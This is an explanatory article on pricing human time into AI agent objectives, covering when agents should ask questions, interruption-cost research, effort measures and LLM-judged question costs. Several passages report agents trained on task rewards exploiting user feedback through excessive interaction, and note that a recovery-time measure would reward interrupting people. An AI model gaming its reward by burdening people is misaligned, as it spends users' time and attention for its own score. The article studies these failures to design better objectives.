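# Pricing human time and attention into AI agent objectives

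## What it means to charge an agent for human time

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing at each step whether to run a tool, produce output or consult a person. Most current agents use a large language model to make these choices. People spend time and effort answering an agent's questions, waiting for it, and checking and fixing its work. Pricing human time means including a penalty for that time and effort in the agent's objective, so that an agent scores higher if it finishes the same task with less human help.

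A coding agent working on an online shop's checkout may have instructions that don't say whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026). The agent can guess and write code for whichever interpretation seems likelier, search the existing tests or issue history for an answer, or ask the developer. A search takes computation and time and may find nothing. A question takes the attention of a developer who may be overseeing several agents at once, as users of OpenAI's Codex already do. A guess seems to take the least effort, but the code may run without errors under the wrong interpretation. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that later development may then build on the mistake, so that correcting it takes more work.

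A request, in this context, is any message by which an agent asks a person for information, a decision, a confirmation or help.

### Why human effort is free by default

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

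Suppose the reward is 1 if the finished code passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. An attempt that passes after six questions to the developer earns the same reward as one that passes after none, so training does not favour the attempt with fewer questions. If questions raise the chance of passing even slightly, training favours asking them, however busy the developer is. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known hazard, in which agents that learn from task rewards can exploit user feedback through extensive interaction.

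In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model with simulated users and, in one variant, rewarded only task success. On a software task, finding the functions that a bug report concerns, the model's accuracy score rose from 38.59 to 56.77. The share of sessions that required little effort from the simulated user fell slightly, from 43.70 to 42.45 per cent, and the model's adherence to users' preferences about interaction fell by almost 12 points. On a web-research task, the low-effort share rose by 2 points, while adherence to preferences fell by more than 16. The effect on effort was small and inconsistent in direction, so the experiment does not show that task rewards always make agents more burdensome, but it does show that task success can improve greatly with little reduction in user effort.

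### Price, budget and total cost

The most direct remedy is a price. If R is the task reward and U the amount of human effort used, the agent maximises the expected value of

R − λU

where λ, the price, is the task reward the agent gives up per unit of effort. In the objective that Yao and colleagues write down, U is simply the number of actions that involve the user. A fixed charge of this kind for each request is a query cost, the simplest form of price. The unit of effort can be finer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a user-attention cost, which charges one unit for every question and up to two more if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. They read λ from the user's side, as the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost.

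An interruption budget limits the number of requests instead of charging for each one. Zhang and colleagues allow an agent up to N questions per task, after which the system refuses any more and the agent has to proceed without an answer. A price requires every request to bring in more than it costs. With a budget of three, the agent can make three requests without charge, though each leaves fewer for later, and it cannot make a fourth even if the whole task depends on it.

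A total-system-cost objective covers all the costs of the human-and-agent system, including human time, waiting, computation and errors, rather than requests alone. Wang and colleagues minimise the sum of four charges: one for each period in which a task remains unfinished, one for each search, one for each question submitted, and one for each answer the person gives. A question that the person answers therefore incurs two charges, one for the interruption and one for the work of replying, while a question that the agent withdraws before anyone has read it incurs only the first. The sum leaves out errors because in their model every answer and every successful search is correct. A designer who cannot assume that has to add a charge for errors.

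### The rule for asking

An agent should ask a person for an answer when the value of that answer exceeds its cost. The value is the expected gain in the task outcome from having the answer before acting.

Suppose the coding agent's guess about the discounts has a 0.7 probability of success, and the developer's answer would raise this to 0.95, since the code may still fail for other reasons. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the answer is worth 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so asking is worthwhile at any price below 0.25. At a price of 0.1, asking has an expected value of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for guessing. At a price of 0.3, the expected value of asking falls to 0.65, so guessing is better.

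Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the general calculation, which they trace to the decision theory of the 1960s. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and from these it computes the expected outcome of the best action open to it now. For a candidate question it then runs through the possible answers. Each answer would change the probabilities and perhaps the best action, and the agent averages the resulting outcomes, weighting each by how likely that answer is. In symbols:

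value(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(beliefs after answer y) − V(present beliefs)

Here V is the expected outcome of the best available action, and the sum runs over the answers y to the question q. The agent subtracts the price from each question's value and asks the question with the largest positive remainder. If no remainder is positive, it acts.

Whether a question is justified therefore depends as much on the stakes as on the agent's uncertainty. Dong and colleagues score a correct guess in an animal-guessing game at 1 and a correct medical diagnosis at 10. With the probabilities above, an answer in the medical setting would be worth 2.5. An answer that cannot change what the agent does is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is.

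Searching complicates the comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search of the tests and issue history costs 0.02 and finds the answer six times in ten, and that after a failed search a guess still succeeds with probability 0.7. The expected results, net of all charges, are these:

| Price of a request | Guess | Ask at once | Search, ask if that fails | Search, guess if that fails |
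|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | **0.89** | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.81 | **0.83** |

If requests have no price, the agent does best to ask the developer immediately, even though the answer is probably in the files, because its objective charges for searching but not for the developer's time. At prices from about 0.03 to 0.25, it does better to search first. Above 0.25, it never asks.

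The rule depends on accurate estimates. In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model itself estimates the probabilities of what the user wants and how they would reply. The method also looks only one question ahead, which can make asking seem less useful than it is. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) explains why in a simpler setting, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. One more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time may assign them zero value and stop too early, even when several together would have changed its choice.

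### Earlier forms of the idea

Software designers were weighing help against interruption before language-model agents existed. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research listed twelve principles for software that shares control with its user in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. One is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while considering the cost of bothering the user needlessly. Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and prepared a calendar entry, whichever had the highest expected utility.

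The program can keep quiet, ask, or act, and the utility of each option depends on whether the user wants the service. Asking is typically less harmful than acting when the user does not want the service, and less helpful than acting when the user does. Asking is therefore the best choice when the probability that the user wants the service falls between two thresholds. The program should keep quiet below the lower threshold and act without asking above the upper one.

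Some made-up utilities show how the penalty for asking moves these thresholds. Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, doing nothing scores 0.3 and 1, and asking scores 0.8 and 0.7. Asking is then best when the probability that the user wants the service is between about 0.38 and 0.78. If the user is busier and both scores for asking drop by 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.67. If they drop by 0.2, asking is never best. In some cases where the agent would have asked, it now does nothing, and in others it acts without confirmation, so a designer who raises the penalty for asking has to consider both effects.

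Horvitz let these utilities vary. The harm from an unwanted action could grow as the user concentrated more deeply on something else, and LookOut's users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

Active learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to reduce human effort by letting the algorithm choose which examples a person should label, instead of giving it a large labelled set in advance. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives the example of a program that learns to tell articles about baseball from articles about hockey. Its accuracy was 81 per cent after 30 labels on articles it chose because it was least sure of them, and 73 per cent after 30 labels on random articles.

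Early work in this field measured its savings in the number of labels, which ignores how much longer some labels take than others. Settles cites figures for speech recordings, where marking the words can take ten times as long as the recording and marking the individual sounds 400 times as long. When he and colleagues examined real annotation times in four data sets, they found that in some domains the time varied considerably between examples and could depend on who did the work. A method that ignored these differences might do no better than picking examples at random. The survey also describes a natural point to stop asking for labels, which is when new data would cost more than the errors the current model makes. This applies the rule for when to ask to a whole course of training.

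In work that first appeared at a 2016 workshop, Krueger and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent sees its reward only if it incurs a query cost, and it tries to maximise total reward minus total query cost. Unlike an active learner, which aims for an accurate model, this agent gains nothing from information that would not change its actions. One of their test environments is a long corridor that forks at the end. Every route leads through the corridor, so the agent should query the rewards only at the two end points.

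### Under-asking and hidden requests

A designer sets a price to curb over-asking, which means making requests whose answers are worth less than the human effort they take. A price that is too high can lead to under-asking, which means acting without a request when the answer would have been worth more than the effort. Yao and colleagues tried penalties of several sizes on each action that involved the user, and found that a penalty could reduce user effort but also harm task performance, because the agent explored less. Not all agents ask too much to begin with. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, under a plain prompt with no charge per question, asked only about 15 per cent of the key questions in a set of programming tasks.

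An overconfident agent can ask too rarely even when the price is well chosen. Suppose the coding agent thinks its guess has a 0.9 chance of being right when the true chance is 0.7. It then computes the value of an answer as 0.05 instead of 0.25, and guesses at any price above 0.05.

The price may also miss part of the effort. A hidden request is any use of human effort that the objective does not record as a request, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, the interruption budget of Zhang and colleagues counts messages, so a message with five questions uses no more of it than a message with one, although their user-attention cost can make up some of the difference by treating bundled questions as harder to read. They also exempt exchanges that the task's rules require, such as proving one's identity, even though these take the user's time too.

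A wrong guess can also take up the person's time, since they have to find and fix the mistake. Sun and colleagues account for this by classing a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague instruction wrongly without asking first. In the checkout example, suppose that repairing a failed attempt takes the developer effort worth 0.5 on the same scale as the reward. Guessing then yields 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, and asking yields 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925, minus the price of the question. Asking is now better at any price below 0.375. An objective that charges for questions but not repairs still sets the limit at 0.25, so the agent guesses when it should ask at prices between 0.25 and 0.375.

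## Deciding which human effort to count and how to measure it

In the checkout example, the developer's repair work had a known size of 0.5, on the same scale as the reward. The designer of a real objective doesn't have that number, and has to decide which parts of a person's effort to record and find a proxy measurement for each.

### What a designer can count

A person may spend effort reading an agent's request, working out the answer, getting back to their own work, and later checking and fixing what the agent produced.

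| Measure | How to obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Count the messages in which the agent asks for something | How hard each request is and when it arrives |
| Minutes spent answering | Time the person from opening a request to replying | Strain, and any time lost after the reply |
| Reading effort | Have people or a language model rate how easy the message is to understand | The work of finding the answer, which can be long even if the question is short |
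| Recovery after an interruption | Compare the person's speed on their own work with and without interruptions | The stress of people who speed up to make up for lost time |
| Review and repair | Time the person while they check and correct the result | Mistakes that nobody has found yet |

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A asks the developer three separate questions, each of which takes half a minute to answer. Agent B asks only one, but the developer needs four minutes to look up the answer. Each interruption also takes the developer a minute to recover from. Agent A's code takes 10 minutes to review. Agent B's takes 25 minutes to review and repair, because it contains a wrong assumption that the agent never asked about. Agent B does better if we count messages, but agent A does better if we count the developer's total time, which is 14.5 minutes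 for agent A and 30 for agent B.

| What the designer counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3 | 1 |
| Minutes answering | 1.5 | 4 |
| Minutes answering and recovering | 4.5 | 5 |
| All minutes, including review and repair | 14.5 | 30 |

Agent B looks better only if the designer counts requests, but that count is the easiest of these figures to get from a log.

Even a simple count needs a rule about which requests to include and whether to count messages or questions. When Zhang and colleagues let customer-service agents ask as much as they liked, the agents sent an average of 2.84 optional requests per conversation, with 5.39 separate questions among them. The agents also sent 3.44 requests that the service's rules required. Including those brings the total to 6.28 messages per conversation.

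Zhang and colleagues used a language model to decide which requests were optional, and two people labelled 100 messages by hand to check it. The model agreed with them 91 per cent of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. All the disagreements affected whether the agent would be penalised for the message, so people following the same written rules would have applied the penalty differently for about one message in ten in this sample.

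### Minutes spent on an answer

A count of requests would be good enough if they all took about the same time to answer, but Settles and colleagues found that times can differ considerably in data labelling. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) compared ways of choosing which sentences people should label, and found that the best method depended on how they measured human effort. Active learning needed 77 per cent fewer hours of human work than random selection to reach 96.5 per cent accuracy on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of labelled English text.

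Haertel and colleagues estimated the hours with a cost model that drew on a study of real annotators, rather than timing a person on every sentence. In *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008) produced models of this kind for people who label text with a machine's help. They modelled sentence-at-a-time and word-at-a-time work separately, and estimated the hourly cost for annotators of various skill levels.

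The same approach would suit an agent. The designer times a sample of people as they answer requests and review results, records the type of request and each person's experience, and fits a model that predicts the minutes. During training, the objective penalizes the agent for the predicted minutes. This is useful because an agent in training often talks to a simulated user, a language model playing the part of a person. Its reply time depends on the computer running it, so it can't be used to measure human time.

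Timestamps from real users also need careful interpretation. A developer who replies two hours after a question arrives may have spent two hours on the problem, or one minute on it after a long meeting. The delay matters to the task, but it is separate from the developer's effort.

### How the cost depends on what the person is doing

A question that takes 30 seconds to answer is more of a nuisance during a presentation than between tasks. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible measure this difference by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert, while in a particular state, such as concentrating alone or talking with someone in the office.

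The software cannot observe the person's state directly. It infers a probability for each state from the application in use, typing and mouse activity, the person's calendar, and sound and video from the office. The expected cost of an interruption is then

cost(interruption) = Σ p(state | evidence) · dollars(interruption, state)

where the sum runs over the possible states.

Suppose a developer would pay $4 to avoid a question while concentrating and $0.50 while doing routine work. If the probability that they are concentrating is 0.8, the question has an expected cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = $3.30. If the developer then closes the file and starts sorting email, the probability might fall to 0.2 and the expected cost to $1.20. An agent with other work to do could save the developer $2.10 by holding the question until then.

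To train a version of the system, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work in their offices while software logged what happened on their computers. Each person later watched the video and marked stretches of time as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. The researchers tested the resulting models on two people, using five hours of recordings from each. For the first person, the model picked the right level 73 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing that person's most common level. For the second, the figures were 64 and 37 per cent. Using computer activity alone, without the camera, microphone or calendar, the models were right 64 per cent of the time for the first person and 60 per cent for the second.

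These accuracies probably overstate how well the method would predict the cost on a new day. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and held back a random 15 per cent of them for testing. One person's cost level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so most test slices came from the same stretch of work as slices in the training data.

The models also transferred poorly between people. When Horvitz and Apacible tested each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to 28 and 32 per cent, worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on data from three people, including these two, reached 55 and 66 per cent. A designer therefore needs some data from the people the agent will interrupt.

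Collecting those data takes effort too. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible) describes a system that occasionally asks users, during a training phase, how interruptible they feel. Each prompt is itself an interruption, so measuring more accurately takes more of users' attention.

### What happens after the interruption

Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment led by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University, in which people did a simple seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, they took longer than normal to complete the next step, because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

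This loss may not show up in the total time for a longer stretch of work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human-resources manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. They answered one batch without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions concerned human resources in one of these batches and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

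The researchers subtracted the time spent on the interruptions themselves and recorded what was left. Participants also rated their experience of each batch on a 20-point scale. The averages were as follows:

| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
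| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails about 10 per cent faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and the number of errors did not change significantly. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. They add that people may slow down just after each interruption and then catch up, which would fit the Cardiff result.

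A designer who measures recovery in minutes would count the interruptions in this experiment as a benefit, since they saved a little over two minutes per batch. An agent trained on that measure would be rewarded for interrupting people. To detect the burden that Mark and colleagues found, the designer has to ask people how they feel, with a short questionnaire such as the experiment's adapted version of NASA's Task Load Index.

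Related questions took no less time than unrelated ones, and the stress ratings were similar. An agent may therefore need the same penalty for asking a developer about the code they are working on as for asking about something else.

The experiment covered only about 20 minutes of interrupted work at a time, and Mark and colleagues could not say whether people would get used to interruptions or grow more stressed over time. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) describes a longer study that followed 40 information workers for two workweeks with computer logs, biosensors and daily surveys. The more time people spent on email, the less productive they felt and the higher their stress. Difficulty focusing partly explained the link with productivity. The study offers only indirect support for penalizing an agent for the strain it causes, because it measured time on email rather than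 interruptions, and demanding weeks may produce both more email and more stress.

### A cost for each question

A simulated user cannot feel stress or lose its place in other work, so a designer who trains or tests an agent on simulated users needs some other way to estimate the burden. The user-attention cost of Zhang and colleagues estimates it from the text of the conversation. Each message in which the agent makes an optional request costs

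1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is the message's readability, from 0 to 20, and v is the value of the question, from 0 to 10. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, acts as a judge and gives both scores. The cost of a whole conversation is the sum over all such messages.

The judge rates five aspects of a message's readability from 1 to 5: whether it is clear what the agent needs and why, whether the message asks one thing or several, whether the user can answer without decoding jargon, whether any requested action is concrete, and whether the message is concise. The judge then gives a separate overall score, and only that score enters the formula.

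The judge rates a question's value using only the conversation up to that question, not the user's reply or the outcome of the task. A question should score high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot find it with its tools, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Because the judge does not use the reply, the agent receives no extra penalty when a sensible question gets an unhelpful answer.

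Suppose a shopping assistant asks in one clear sentence which size the customer wants, and the judge gives the message r = 18 and v = 9. The cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. If the assistant instead sends a long message full of product codes to ask about a price already on the product page, and the judge gives it r = 8 and v = 2, the cost is 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. This is twice the cost of the first message, but counting messages would treat the two as equal.

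The two surcharges add at most 2 units, so a request that sends the user through an hour of old receipts can count for at most three times as much as the easiest yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights for the surcharges in advance, and they describe the result as a scale for comparison rather than a measurement of time.

The value term also differs from the other two because a pointless question need not take longer to answer than a useful one. Any penalty on requests already discourages pointless questions, and the value term penalises them again. At λ = 0.1, a question with r = 18 reduces the reward by 0.12 if v = 9 and by 0.19 if v = 2. This extra penalty makes sense as a measure of human effort only if people find pointless questions more of a burden.

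### Checking the judge

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether people score questions the way the judge does. Two annotators compared 80 pairs of messages for readability and another 80 for value. The judge agreed with them 90 per cent of the time on both. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on readability and 87.5 per cent on value.

Another judge, xAI's Grok-4.6, did worse with the same instructions and pairs. It agreed with the annotators only 76.9 per cent of the time on value, and its agreement on readability was almost 19 points below that of GPT-5.6-Sol. In nearly all its disagreements on value, only one side called a tie. The comparison favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because the researchers had developed the scoring instructions with that model and used its scores to select the pairs. A designer who changes the judge should still check the new one against people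 before using it.

The choice of judge also affects the size of the charge. On a sample of 1,989 questions, the average reading surcharge was 0.16 with GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.27 with Grok-4.6. The value scores partly offset this difference, so the average charge per question would be about 1.49 units with GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.58 with Grok-4.6. At the same λ, an agent's penalty for identical behaviour would be about 6 per cent higher with Grok-4.6.

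GPT-5.6-Sol also favoured messages from OpenAI's models on readability. The annotators preferred those messages too, but less strongly. This difference could distort comparisons between agents built on different companies' models, but it should largely cancel out when a designer compares two versions of an agent built on the same model.

### Does the cost match what people find tiring?

In a separate study, two other annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair covered the same task and came from the same model, either GPT-6-Astra or GPT-5.4. In 60 pairs, the agent asked a different number of questions in each conversation. In the other 60, it asked the same number in both, but the user-attention cost differed by at least half a unit. The annotators did not see the costs or know which version of the agent they were reading. For each pair, they said which conversation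 was more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions, or that the two were the same.

When the two conversations in a pair had equal counts, the annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75 per cent of the answers that were not ties (95 per cent interval, 64.5 to 84.9). A count cannot distinguish the conversations in these pairs, so the formula contains information that a count lacks. However, Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with a clear difference in cost, and agreement would probably be lower for conversations with more similar costs.

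They then ranked the same pairs by one part of the formula at a time:

| Ranking by | Agreement on which conversation was more tiring |
|---|---|
| Full user-attention cost | 75.0% |
| Question value alone | 73.6% |
| Reading effort alone | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the questions | 56.7% |

Value accounted for most of the effect, which supports the extra penalty for pointless questions. The results for reading effort and question length were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from chance. But the study had little chance of detecting an effect of reading effort, because the paired conversations hardly differed in it. The median difference was 0.10 units, compared with 0.70 for value. A designer whose agent writes long technical messages should test the reading effort term on their own data before dropping it.

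The number of questions only partly predicts how tiring people find a conversation. In pairs of conversations with different numbers of questions, annotators said the one with more questions had the more burdensome questions in 90.8 per cent of answers, but found it more tiring overall in only 62.5 per cent. Other parts of a conversation, such as long explanations and status reports, may also tire people, and the formula leaves them out.

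All the conversations in the study were between an agent and a simulated user, and the annotators only read them afterwards. Nobody had to stop their own work, look up an order number or find their place again. The study therefore measures how tiring a conversation looks to an observer, not the recovery time and stress that Hodgetts, Jones and Mark and their colleagues measured in people doing the work. A designer could include these effects by replacing the fixed 1 in the formula with an estimate of the kind that Horvitz and Apacible computed, so that the same question counts for more while the user is concentrating. The designer would then have to convert the estimate from dollars into the formula's units and check the new total against ratings from people who had answered the questions themselves.

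## Setting the price of a request

After measuring human effort in minutes, dollars or units of user attention, the designer still has to set λ in the objective R − λU. The agent also has to estimate the value of each answer, which is usually harder. Researchers began with small artificial problems in which that value is defined exactly.

### How long an answer stays useful

Krueger and colleagues first study their query cost in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option gives a random reward around an unknown average. Seeing a reward incurs the query cost, but the agent receives every reward whether or not it sees it. The agent also knows how many rounds there will be.

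In this problem, an answer is worth more when more rounds remain. Suppose the agent currently prefers option A, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that option B yields 0.1 more per round. Finding out for certain would gain the agent 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per round on average, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds but 1 over 100 rounds. If a query costs 2, the agent should not query with 100 rounds left, because even a perfect answer would be worth less than the query costs.

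The best plan is to do all the querying at the start and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a query learns nothing in that round and faces the same decision in the next with less time left to use the answer. This holds when the averages and the price stay fixed. If a person's wishes change, or the person is busy now but free in an hour, a later question can be worth asking even if an earlier one was not.

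In the checkout example, the developer's answer about discounts was worth 0.25 to the coding agent on one task. If the same rule comes up in ten similar tasks and the agent keeps the answer, it could be worth up to 2.5, or less if the agent would have learned the rule from a failed attempt anyway. The agent should then ask even at a price of 0.3, although guessing would be better if there were only one task. An objective that scores each task separately leaves out the answer's value for the other nine tasks, so the agent asks too rarely.

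### Approximating the value

If each option gives either a fixed reward or nothing, an exact solution exists, but the agent has to plan over every combination of successes and failures it might see. With K options and n rounds, the number of combinations grows roughly as n to the power 2K. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^16 combinations for two options and 10^48 for six.

Standard bandit methods don't help an agent decide when to query. They explore by trying options that might have high rewards, but querying never increases the reward. Pricing queries also makes it more expensive to distinguish similar options, because the agent pays the full price for each look, however small the difference between them. If it could see every reward for free, it would lose only that small difference while learning which option is better. In the worst case, the total loss over n rounds grows as n^(2/3)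 with priced queries instead of n^(1/2). For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would need to bring its second-favourite option level with its favourite. It also estimates how much it would lose in total if it stuck with its favourite for all the remaining rounds. It pays for a query only if

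λ · m < α · (expected loss from never querying again)

where α controls how eager the agent is to query. Suppose λ is 2, m is 40 and α is 1, so changing its mind would cost the agent 80. If it expects to lose 0.02 per round by committing now, the loss is 200 with 10,000 rounds left, and it should query. With 1,000 rounds left the loss is 20, and it should stop.

In tests over 10,000 rounds at query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but its performance held up better when the cost changed. Two of the other methods did not take the cost into account and sometimes did badly as a result.

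In tasks with several steps, the agent also has to decide which rewards to query. One rule that Krueger and colleagues tried sets the number of queries for each action in proportion to the value of knowing its reward and the number of episodes left, and in inverse proportion to the price. This rule did well in the forked corridor, where it made no queries on the stretch that every route shares. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it queried too much and lost to a method that simulated whole querying plans in advance. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when the price was high. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these experiments as a rigorous evaluation of the methods.

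An agent may also need fewer answers as it learns. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that loses some reward each time it measures the state of its environment, such as its position on a grid. When it doesn't measure, it relies on its own estimate of where its last move took it. As the estimate improved, the agent measured less often, and its reward after these deductions was higher than that of standard methods that measure at every step. The agent started with a slight preference for measuring, so that it would observe enough to build the estimate. Without such a preference, an agent that faces the full price of human answers from the beginning might stop asking before it has learned what the answers are worth.

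### Questions about what a person wants

In many tasks, the agent is unsure about the person's preferences rather than about facts. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns a user's preferences by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. The robot measures the value of a question in bits of information about those preferences. A yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers are equally likely and the reply is certain to be right. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected information, picks the question with the highest remainder, and stops when every remainder is negative.

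Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal because information has diminishing returns. Suppose the best available question would provide 0.3 bits and cost the equivalent of 0.4, for a net value of −0.1. Five questions would then have a net value of at most five times that, or −0.5, so asking more questions cannot make up for the loss on the first.

This seems to contradict Krueger and colleagues, who found that an agent stops too early if it values observations one at a time. The results differ because one agent seeks information and the other seeks task reward. Every useful reply adds some information, and the first usually adds the most, whereas a reply that adds no task reward alone may add a lot when combined with others. A designer who measures value in bits gets a simple and provably optimal stopping rule, but the agent may then spend the user's time on preferences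 that don't affect the task. The price is also harder to choose, since few people could say how many bits of information a minute of their time is worth.

In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues avoided that problem by working backwards. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point where the robot's estimate of the user's preferences had stopped improving much, and computed the cost that would make the robot stop there. They then applied the average cost to 100 new simulated users, and the rule stopped close to the best point in all four environments. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result with costs tuned the same way. These tests show that the rule can stop at sensible points given a suitable cost, but the cost came from the robot's learning curve and was unrelated to anyone's time.

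A harder question takes more effort to answer and can also provide less information. Suppose a robot unsure of the right speed asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because the answer would rule out half the possibilities. The user can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the reply is close to random. Bıyık and colleagues score a question by subtracting the uncertainty the user would have in choosing from the robot's uncertainty about the reply, so this question scores close to zero. In tests with 15 participants on simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, participants found the questions chosen this way easier than those from an older method, which often produces near-identical options.

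In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks easy questions while it works. It chooses what to ask, and when, to maximise the expected value of asking.

Assistance games go further by treating questions as part of the task. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their colleagues from 2014 to 2020. The agent and the person share one payoff, which depends on preferences that only the person knows, and asking is one of the agent's moves. A coding agent in such a game could build the payment form first and ask about discounts when it reached them. If it found that the shop had no loyalty scheme, it would have no reason to ask. According to *AssistanceZero*, training on people's ratings of single responses instead discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions.

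If the shared payoff includes the person's effort, then λ is itself one of the preferences the agent is unsure about. The agent could start with a rough estimate and revise it based on how the person reacts to being asked. However, the agent would have to plan over everything the person might want and every answer they might give, and the number of combinations grows very quickly, as it does in the bandit problem.

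### Letting a language model estimate the value

Dong and colleagues avoid most of that computation by having a language model estimate the probabilities and looking only one question ahead. They compared this method with four others: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold, and letting the model decide whether to ask. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal-guessing and medical-diagnosis games, after subtracting the price of all questions. At each price, the researchers searched nine settings for the best alternative.

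| Price per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | **8.64** |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | **0** | −0.96 |

A designer who fixes a confidence threshold implicitly sets a price on questions, because the best threshold falls from 90 to 50 per cent as that price rises. The value-of-information method takes the price as given and does not need a tuned threshold, which makes its lead at the three lower prices more impressive.

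At the highest price, the agent's questions cost more than they earned, probably because the model overestimated how much the answers would improve its guess. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. A correct diagnosis scores ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so a mistake in the probabilities has a larger effect on a question's estimated value. Looking only one question ahead cannot explain the loss, since it tends to make questions seem less valuable than they are.

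A designer who sets a price of 0.20 may therefore get an agent that behaves as if the price were lower. Raising λ to compensate could work on average, but it would also suppress questions whose value the model had estimated correctly. It is better to correct the probabilities, for instance by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

Dong and colleagues describe the price as the user's cognitive load, but they chose the numbers themselves and gave every question the same price. They regard this as a first approximation and note that their rule would work with any other measure of cost. The agent chose from closed questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. An open question such as "How should discounts work?" has too many possible answers for the agent to consider them all.

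### One agent for many prices

A trained agent usually has one price built into its behaviour, so changing the price requires retraining it. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead include the price in the agent's input and train the agent to adjust its behaviour to it.

Their assistant receives questions that may have several meanings, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It can guess, answer for both teams, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

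accuracy − λ · (clarifying questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

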